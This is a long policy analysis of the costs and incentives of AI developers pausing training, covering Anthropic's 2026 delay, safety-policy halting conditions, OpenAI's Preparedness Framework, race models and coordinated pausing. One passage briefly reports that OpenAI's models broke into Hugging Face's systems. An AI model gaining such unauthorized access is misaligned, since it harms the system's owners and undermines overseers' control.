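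Amodei has an interest in describing the gap as narrow, because a narrow gap makes his company's restraint look more generous and supports his case for rules that apply to everyone. Meta's recovery in 2026 partly tests his estimates. Meta trailed two Chinese models on most benchmarks in April and reached the frontier by October, so a company with enough money and computing power can close a sizable gap in about six months. This roughly fits Amodei's estimates, but his "few months" applied only to the leading US companies, since Meta was behind China for part of the year.

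Comparing public models can also be misleading about who is ahead. Anthropic's August risk report, discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), described a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company planned to use only internally. A rival that matched Mythos 5 that month would have seemed level with Anthropic but would still have been behind. Other developers may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

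A rival may gain less than a week for each week that the leader waits. Followers can't train on the output of models that Anthropic holds back, so the release pause may slow some of the companies that are catching up. The pause would matter less to OpenAI or Google, which depend less on copying.

OpenAI had also lost 20 to 25 days of RL on some of its best models between late July and October 1. If those days are comparable with Anthropic's six weeks, Anthropic lost only about three weeks relative to OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the companies delayed different stages of training and Anthropic had paused some RL as well. Google had announced no similar stop. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

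### What six weeks are worth

METR has published a measure that can turn lost time into lost ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a rival keeps up that pace while a developer makes no progress at all, the rival gains:

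growth in task length = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

Six weeks is 1.38 months, so the length of tasks a model can handle would grow by a factor of 2^0.383, or about 1.30. If two developers both had models that could handle 27-hour tasks and one paused for six weeks, the other would reach 35 hours by the time the first restarted.

| Length of delay | Growth in task length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
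|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.07 | 12% | 4% |
| 2 weeks | 1.09 | 15% | 5% |
| 6 weeks | 1.30 | 46% | 15% |
| 13 weeks | 1.78 | 100% | 33% |

The first two rows match the longest estimate for OpenAI's September stop and the length of its August pause. Neither interruption would have weakened OpenAI's competitive position much, even if all its research had stopped.

The doubling time is uncertain, but the result doesn't depend on it much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives task lengths of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Those figures imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every 4 months in the second. At those rates, task length grows by a factor of between 1.27 and 1.43 in six weeks.

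The bigger problem is the assumption that the delayed developer makes no progress. Better RL, data and software also let models complete longer tasks, as new pretraining does, and Anthropic can keep improving these during the delay. If half of its progress continued, the factor for six weeks would fall from 1.30 to 1.14. If 80 percent continued, it would be about 1.05. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost progress when the run starts, because a later run can use better methods.

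Two other effects could increase the loss. Moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build models slows the research that was supposed to continue. And if models increasingly speed up AI research, a developer that gets its next model six weeks late also starts work on the following one with weaker tools, so the gap could grow after the delay ends.

### How a lost lead becomes lost money

Lotz notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the competitive cost of slowing down. Neither has put a dollar figure on it. The most direct financial loss comes from selling a better model later than planned. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, and the analyst Jeff Pu expected it to grow by about 10 percent in November, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026).

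Six weeks of growth at that rate would bring annualized revenue to about $92 billion. If a delay prevented all of that growth, Anthropic would earn almost $1 billion a month less. This is an extreme case, because much of the growth comes from models already on sale. At even a tenth of that rate, the lost revenue would exceed the estimated idle cost of the six-week delay in less than three weeks. Any lost revenue would not appear until 2027, because the postponed model would have needed months of training before its release.

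Customers might also leave for a rival with a better model. In September, Nolan described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers defected, but she gave no figures for customers who had switched. Anthropic's revenue grew during the autumn, so it probably didn't lose many customers after the August pause. That growth is weaker evidence about the longer delay, and it doesn't show what would happen if a rival pulled clearly ahead.

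The evidence on staff suggests more of a benefit from slowing down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a particular responsible practice. He is a chief executive praising his own strategy, but other people's behavior gives his claim some support. Nolan reported in November that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Delaying a run may help keep such people. It could also drive away researchers who want to train the best model as soon as possible, although none had publicly given that as a reason for leaving.

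Anthropic could wait six weeks without asking investors for more money. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had completed the largest initial public offering on record shortly before the announcement, raising $81 billion. A developer that needed to raise money during a pause would be in a much weaker position, since investors could demand an early restart or a lower share price.

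### Anthropic's share price after the announcement

The market's reaction was the immediately visible part of the cost. In August, Heath had written that it was hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if a listed company paused as OpenAI had. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on November 30. They opened about 7 percent higher, according to Nolan, and had reached $103 when Europa Press's *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026) linked the rise to the delay. They closed at $106.45.

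| Date | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, first day of trading | Just over $97 at the close | 17% above the $83 offering price |
| November 20 | | Fell more than 10% |
| Week of November 23 | Low of $73.85 | |
| November 27 | $91.88 at the close | Up 10.98% |
| November 30, announcement | $106.45 at the close | Up 15.86% |

The general market's gain cannot account for the whole rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45 percent that day. Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the index, about 13 percentage points of the rise would remain unexplained.

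But the shares had been moving by similar amounts without any news of a delay. They closed 17 percent above the offering price on their first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and fell by more than 10 percent on their second, during a wider sell-off of AI companies (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). They reached their low of $73.85 the week before the announcement (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026) and were already recovering by the last trading day before it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

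Economists usually judge such a reaction by comparing it with the share's normal daily movements. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before then, and had moved more than 10 percent on at least two of them. A 16 percent rise is large even by that standard, but its size alone doesn't show that the announcement caused it.

Investors also had other news to consider. 金融界 connected the rise with rumors that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations. Over the weekend, people in the industry had also discussed rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors who believed these might have bought shares because such a breakthrough suggested that Anthropic had an unusually powerful model. The essay contained several announcements, including the release pause, the staff moves and the legislative proposals, and investors may have liked some and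 disliked others.

The price does put a rough limit on how badly investors took the delay. If the delay had lowered the share price by 5 percent, everything else that day would have had to raise it by about 22 percent. The delay may therefore have had a small negative effect, but it cannot have caused a collapse in confidence. Later prices are even harder to interpret. By December 2, the shares had risen 34 percent in a week, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, expected insider sales and the planned launch of futures trading to affect the price next.

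Investors were also reacting to a six-week delay with a restart planned for January, at a company whose revenue was growing by about 10% a month. If Anthropic extends the delay in January because its safeguards still aren't good enough, the share price will depend on whether investors accept a wait with no known end.

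## Written promises to halt: Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework

Anthropic's written policy probably did not require it to delay its next model. In 2023 the company promised to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and kept a duty to delay only in narrow circumstances, mainly while it holds a clear lead. OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it slowed the work and paused part of it, but some training continued.

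Each company decides for itself whether it has met a halting condition. If it breaks its published policy, California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, about the cost of running the example cluster of 100,000 chips for four hours. A developer therefore has little financial reason to keep a promise to halt unless continuing would damage its business, and its reasons to continue get stronger as a run nears its end.

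### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic (2023) built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level sets out the protections that the company must have ready for models with certain abilities. Anthropic committed to pause any broad increase in its models' abilities if it could not provide the protections for the next level.

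Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model during training each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the amount of computing, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a test showed warning signs and the next level's protections were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If the protections were not ready, it would pause and check whether the test had been too strict.

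After a false alarm, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the company had defined that level and built the protections for storing such a model. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

Anthropic intended the tests to give warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear. A model that narrowly passed one test would then have reached only two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next, so training could continue during testing without leaving the chips idle. In practice, the margin was hard to measure. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The company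 dropped the figure in 2024.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training." A company that keeps enough cash for a halt can keep paying its take-or-pay contracts while it fixes the problem. The nearest equivalent in the 2025 version's governance commitments is a promise to prepare and rehearse procedures for pausing. Rehearsals make a stop quicker and more orderly, but the company still needs money to cover its costs during the pause.

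Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still contained a clear halting condition. Anthropic would compare models in pretraining with any existing model that needed ASL-3 security, a standard meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. If the new model was at least as capable and the security wasn't ready, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training." Once it was ready, training could resume even if the safeguards for releasing the model were unfinished.

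Under its policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable protections, on the reasoning that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces this clause to the policy's second version, from 2024. In 2023, Anthropic had allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe, and had expressly ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to justify its own.

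### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment. It moved more expensive measures, such as security strong enough to prevent theft by most government-backed attackers, to its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

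Two duties to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

| Version | When Anthropic must stop or delay | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model approaches a danger level before the protections are ready | The protections are ready |
| May 2025 | A model in pretraining matches one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security isn't ready | The security is ready |
| February 2026, Anthropic ahead | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of a significant lead |
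| February 2026, careful rivals | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Anthropic matches its rivals' safety |

A "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

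The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was safe enough to continue. Anthropic must now delay under the lead clause only if there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, so uncertainty about rivals' unreleased models favors continuing. Anthropic also judges when its lead is no longer significant, and the policy doesn't specify how many weeks ahead it must be.

The clause probably did not apply in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic said then that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up research, which would satisfy the first half of the condition. But leading US developers are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic would have struggled to find clear evidence that no rival would soon have a similar model. The duty that applies when rivals are careful is just as hard to trigger, because it lapses if even one company with a comparable model is careless.

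In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it may pause in other situations too, and in the July version it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This wording allows a pause but sets no condition that requires one. Anthropic used this option in November, when it delayed its next model though it was not obliged to.

### Anthropic's argument for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Its pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic conceded in February that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

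Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. A two-week pause costs tens of millions of dollars in idle chips, but a halt lasting years could end Anthropic's business as a frontier developer.

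Karnofsky also argues that the promise was distorting the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could be extremely damaging, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, but it is a serious problem for any halting condition, because the people who run the test know how damaging a positive result could be.

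Anthropic had already faced this difficulty on February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case but would not have triggered an automatic pause. The higher thresholds would have involved similar judgments with far more money at stake.

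Another argument is that a pause might not persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large controlled trial. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this "grey zone," where a company that stopped would seem to be raising a false alarm.

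He predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. The events of 2026 neither confirm nor refute this. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its framework, but the release slipped by only several weeks.

### The case against the change

Critics of the rewrite argue that a promise to pause had value even if Anthropic was unlikely to carry it out. Williams and Freund point out that, while the promise was in force, releasing a model without adequate protections would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. An actual pause would also have credibly signaled that the company believed its own warnings. A report in which the company admits high risk but justifies going ahead will not cause the same alarm.

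They also worry that other developers will follow. Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if Anthropic calls its own pause commitment unrealistic, those companies have an excuse to weaken theirs.

The loss of trust may be harder to repair. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses was bound to keep him from steering toward the Sirens.

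Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but notes that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. The footnote was public, so the promise was always conditional. But staff who wanted to reassure outsiders had little reason to mention the footnote, and those outsiders may have joined, funded or defended the company because of the promise.

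Williams and Freund first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more positively. They argue that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the promise and obeyed it, and that keeping the promise but using the footnote would have encouraged the company to play down how much risk its models added. They prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. The rewrite also introduced regular risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Still, they think Anthropic could have made less demanding promises without waiting for rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for releasing models above a certain ability.

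### OpenAI's halt at the Critical level

A 2023 draft of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, barred the company from further developing any model that still scored "critical" for danger, the level above "high," once safeguards were taken into account.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

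In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI's response in each area is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

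The word "specified" greatly affects the cost of a halt, because writing a standard may take days while building the systems to meet it may take months. OpenAI says elsewhere in the framework that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so it could not write a standard and then ignore it. But the halt can end once the standard exists, and the company's leaders make the final decision on whether the safeguards are good enough.

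OpenAI had not yet worked out those standards when it published the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading from the time, noted this and concluded that the document wasn't much of a commitment. An undefined standard could make a halt longer than necessary, because OpenAI would have to design the safeguards while its chips sat idle. It could also shorten the halt, because a company under pressure could set the standard at whatever it had already built.

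The halt for self-improving AI would come at a time when a delay loses more progress than usual. One sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. At that speed, a two-week halt would lose as much progress as OpenAI made in ten weeks in 2024.

OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as reported in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

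These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's 2025 footnote because OpenAI must remain more careful than the company it is responding to. But a careless rival could still lower the standard for everyone, since each developer could become less safe without breaking its promise as long as it stayed slightly stricter than the least careful one.

### What OpenAI did when Astra might be Critical

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's hacking abilities on the evening of August 6 and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then let work on the model continue only under stricter security rules.

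Whether the slowdown kept OpenAI's promise depends on how one reads its framework. If the framework requires a halt only when a model has definitely reached Critical, OpenAI did more than it had to, because it had said only that it could not rule that level out. Axios, however, reported that the framework required the slowdown. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have removed the ambiguity, because it treated a model that might have crossed a threshold as if it had.

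If the uncertain result did trigger the halt, continuing any training of Astra looks like a breach on a plain reading of "halt further development." OpenAI's best defense would be that its stricter rules were the standards it had promised to specify. If they were, the halt could have ended almost immediately.

The framework quickly changed what OpenAI did, but the company chose a cheaper response than a complete stop. The episode is good evidence that a written threshold can make a developer slow down, but weaker evidence that a developer would stop a whole run, since the framework's wording let OpenAI avoid doing so.

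OpenAI may also have reached the threshold earlier, according to experts cited in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). They raised the possibility in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not one of those models. If the experts were right, OpenAI should have halted work on a different model two weeks before its announcement about Astra, and nobody outside the company could have made that decision.

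On August 18, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). In May, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI had to make some revision because it had never specified the Critical safeguards. The timing is still awkward, since it began rewriting the halting condition in August, the same month that the condition became expensive for it to keep. The promise will be stronger if the new version lists safeguards that must be working before a run resumes, but little of it will remain if OpenAI can continue whenever its leaders consider the risk acceptable.

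### How twelve developers' frameworks compare

Most developers have promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs itself. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

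Under that standard, a company should decide in advance how much risk it will accept and what level of protection each warning sign requires. If it can't achieve that protection, it should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent overall and 21 percent for risk treatment, which includes safeguards. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

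Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing pauses, and they often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured their own risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and different assessors might have scored the same text differently. Conduct can differ from what the text requires. For example, OpenAI's response to Astra was more cautious than one reading of its text required and less cautious than another required. Low scores are still useful to outsiders, because nobody can later prove that a company broke its word if it promised only that it "may consider" pausing.

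### When keeping a promise pays

A developer that considers only its own finances gains by stopping when:

avoided losses + penalty for breach > idle cost + stranded work + cost of lost time

Avoided losses are the lawsuits, repairs and lost customers the developer expects to avoid by stopping. The penalty for breach includes fines and the loss of trust among customers, employees and governments. The cost of lost time is the profit the developer gives up because its model arrives later and rivals catch up.

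Suppose a halting condition stops the example cluster for two weeks, with an idle cost of $16.8 million (the figure for 80 percent reuse) and almost no stranded work. If the lost time costs another $100 million, stopping costs about $117 million. If the only penalty for continuing is a $1 million fine, stopping makes financial sense only if the developer expects it to prevent at least $116 million of its own losses.

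If an accident would cost the developer $2 billion, stopping therefore pays only if it lowers the chance of an accident by at least 5.8 percentage points. But most of the harm might fall on other people. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the same accident would do $200 billion of damage in total, stopping would be worthwhile for society if it lowered the chance by 0.06 percentage points. If the reduction is between those two figures, a developer that follows its financial interest will continue even though stopping would be better for society.

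A developer takes harm to others into account only if a court or regulator makes it do so, or if its own conscience leads it to. California's law puts only weak pressure on developers to do this. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a large developer for violating the developer's own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may even discourage developers from making specific promises, because promising less reduces their risk of a violation.

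Loss of trust could be a much larger penalty, since even a 1 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would erase about $15 billion. But investors might punish a company for stopping the training of a valuable model rather than for continuing it. The penalty also depends on outsiders recognizing a breach, so a company can reduce the penalty by making a vague promise or by rewriting the promise before the condition for stopping is met.

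Anthropic's lead clause requires the company to delay while no rival is close, when lost time does little competitive harm, and releases it once its lead has shrunk. This makes the promise much easier to keep, but it also means the promise offers no protection in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to take risks.

### Why the temptation grows late in a run

For a developer that would have to abandon a run, the cost of stopping rises as the run progresses. Suppose the finished model would be worth $1,500 million to the developer and the whole run costs $1,000 million, spread evenly. If x is the share of the run already complete, the gain from continuing, in millions of dollars, is:

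gain = 1,500 − 1,000 × (1 − x)

| Share complete | Spending still to come | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 million | $600 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $1,000 million |
| 90% | $100 million | $1,400 million |

At 10 percent complete, the developer would abandon the run if expected losses and penalties exceeded $600 million. At 90 percent, the threshold would be $1.4 billion. The same test result could therefore lead the developer to stop in the first week but not in the last.

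This calculation excludes the $900 million already spent at 90 percent. If the model turned out to be worth only $50 million, a sensible developer would stop and save $50 million. Finishing it because of the money already spent would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

Take-or-pay contracts make the temptation to continue strong from the start. The formula assumes stopping saves all the remaining spending, but if the developer owes the money anyway and can't use the chips for anything else, stopping saves nothing, and continuing is worth the full $1,500 million at every stage. If other work recovers 80 percent of the chips' value, continuing is worth $780 million at 10 percent complete and $1,420 million at 90 percent.

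A halting condition is easier to honor late in training if the run can resume afterward. The developer loses some time and some use of its chips, and the $1.5 billion model is delayed but still mostly within reach. The condition is harder to honor if the pause has no clear end or the repair requires returning to a much earlier checkpoint, because the developer may then see the halt as losing the model.

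Testing early helps for the same reason, but a schedule that requires a test after each fourfold increase in computing doesn't guarantee early tests. If one test falls a quarter of the way through a run, the next comes at the end. In the example, continuing is worth $750 million at the first test and $1,500 million at the second. Testing at every tenth of the run would cost more, but the developer would be more likely to get a warning while it can still afford to act on it.

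### What models of an AI race predict

Developers also have to consider what their rivals will do. The best-known formal model of this is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which first appeared in 2013. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level.

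A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing another team win safely is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The model is solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve by changing its own. If the teams know nobody's skill, including their own, each chooses:

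safety = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams and μ measures how widely their skill can vary. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, that chance rises to 80 percent. With two teams and enmity reduced to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

The result changes when everyone knows everyone's skill. The leader then chooses:

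safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With e = 1, the leader's level of safety equals its lead, because if it took any more care, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. In the two-team example, the average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when neither team has any information. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this surprising, since one might expect more information to make a race safer.

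Anthropic's lead clause follows the same logic, because the company will use its lead for safety only until the lead is no longer significant. The model suggests that such a promise protects the public only as much as the lead allows, which isn't much, since leads are a few months at most.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualified the finding about information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that when capabilities are revealed, rivals that discover they are level may cut safety further, while those that discover a wide gap may relax. The overall effect depends partly on how decisive a small lead is. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues modeled how such behavior spreads among competitors and found that the case for regulation depends on how long the race lasts and how risky it is to cut corners. When the risk is low, regulation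 can hold back useful innovation.

All these models simplify the decision to stop a run. In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot pause after a bad test and resume two weeks later. One team also wins everything that matters. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold models successfully while the lead has passed back and forth between them, so a short delay is less damaging than losing the race in the model. That may help explain why both companies slowed down in 2026 despite being close rivals.

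Karnofsky doubts that the situation is even a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather continue whatever the other does, but both would prefer a joint stop to a race. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning," but a company in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would do the same. A promise to stop on condition that others stop could work if those companies would accept a pause that applied to everyone. If they would rather race than stop together, only an outside penalty could change their decision.

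## Proposals for all developers to stop or slow together

If all the leading developers stopped training at the same time, none of them would lose ground to the others, but each would still owe rent on its chips and release its next model late. In the earlier two-week example, stopping cost a developer about $117 million, made up of $16.8 million for idle chips and an assumed $100 million for lost time. If three-quarters of that $100 million was business that rivals would have taken, a joint stop would save the developer $75 million and cut its total cost to about $42 million. Assuming an accident would cost the developer $2 billion, a joint stop would make financial sense if it lowered the chance of an accident by about 2 percentage points, compared with 5.8 if the developer stopped alone.

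If four developers with clusters of that size stopped together, they would lose $67 million worth of compute in total, even if each put 80 percent of its chips to equally valuable work. Reusing the chips might also be harder, because all four would have spare capacity at once and could not easily rent it to one another.

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for shared limits on AI development. They had not publicly agreed on a test result that would make them both stop, and competition law made such an agreement risky.

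### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for joint stops in *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper for the research group GovAI. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
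4. The developers study the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. In another, developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they will all pause. A third adds a single auditor that tests every participant's models. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

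Coordinated pausing could lead developers to report test results more honestly. Karnofsky felt heavy pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, since finding them could have forced Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. Under coordinated pausing, the rivals would have to stop too, so reporting such abilities would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage.

If one developer's model caused every developer to stop, its rivals would have to pay for the stop too. They might also suspect a developer that had fallen behind of raising an alarm to gain time. A shared auditor could ease that suspicion by giving every model the same tests.

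The cost depends heavily on what counts as "related" work. OpenAI's September stop followed a gap in its own network restrictions. Under a broad rule, Anthropic and Google might have had to stop similar training for the same 6 to 11 days, at an idle cost of $7 million to $66 million each on the example cluster. They could have continued training under a narrow rule after checking their own restrictions.

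Alaga and Schuett considered the scheme promising but singled out antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on, as an obstacle. Most of the antitrust risk comes from agreeing in advance to pause, whether or not the developers share an auditor. The risk is lower for a developer that pauses alone under public pressure, because it has made no agreement with competitors, or for one that can cite a statute requiring the pause.

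### The employees' letter and Amodei's September plan

A joint stop or slowdown had little visible support from the companies until July 28, 2026, when 1,134 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, among the signers. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Deseret News (2026) reported that the letter had 1,376 signatures by mid-August, at least a quarter of them anonymous.

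Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the letter's signers wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. Deseret News described them as asking developers to slow down until people could control the models, but the letter's statement that society "may need the option to buy time" supports Nolan's narrower account. The letter didn't require anyone to stop, so it cost the companies nothing in idle chips. The tools would still matter later, because a developer has little reason to join a stop if it can't tell whether the others have stopped.

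*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) turned the idea into a three-step plan. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

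Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. They cannot order a company to stop a run, but they could tell outsiders whether it had stopped.

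Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training." He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Under his plan, therefore, no test result would automatically stop a run.

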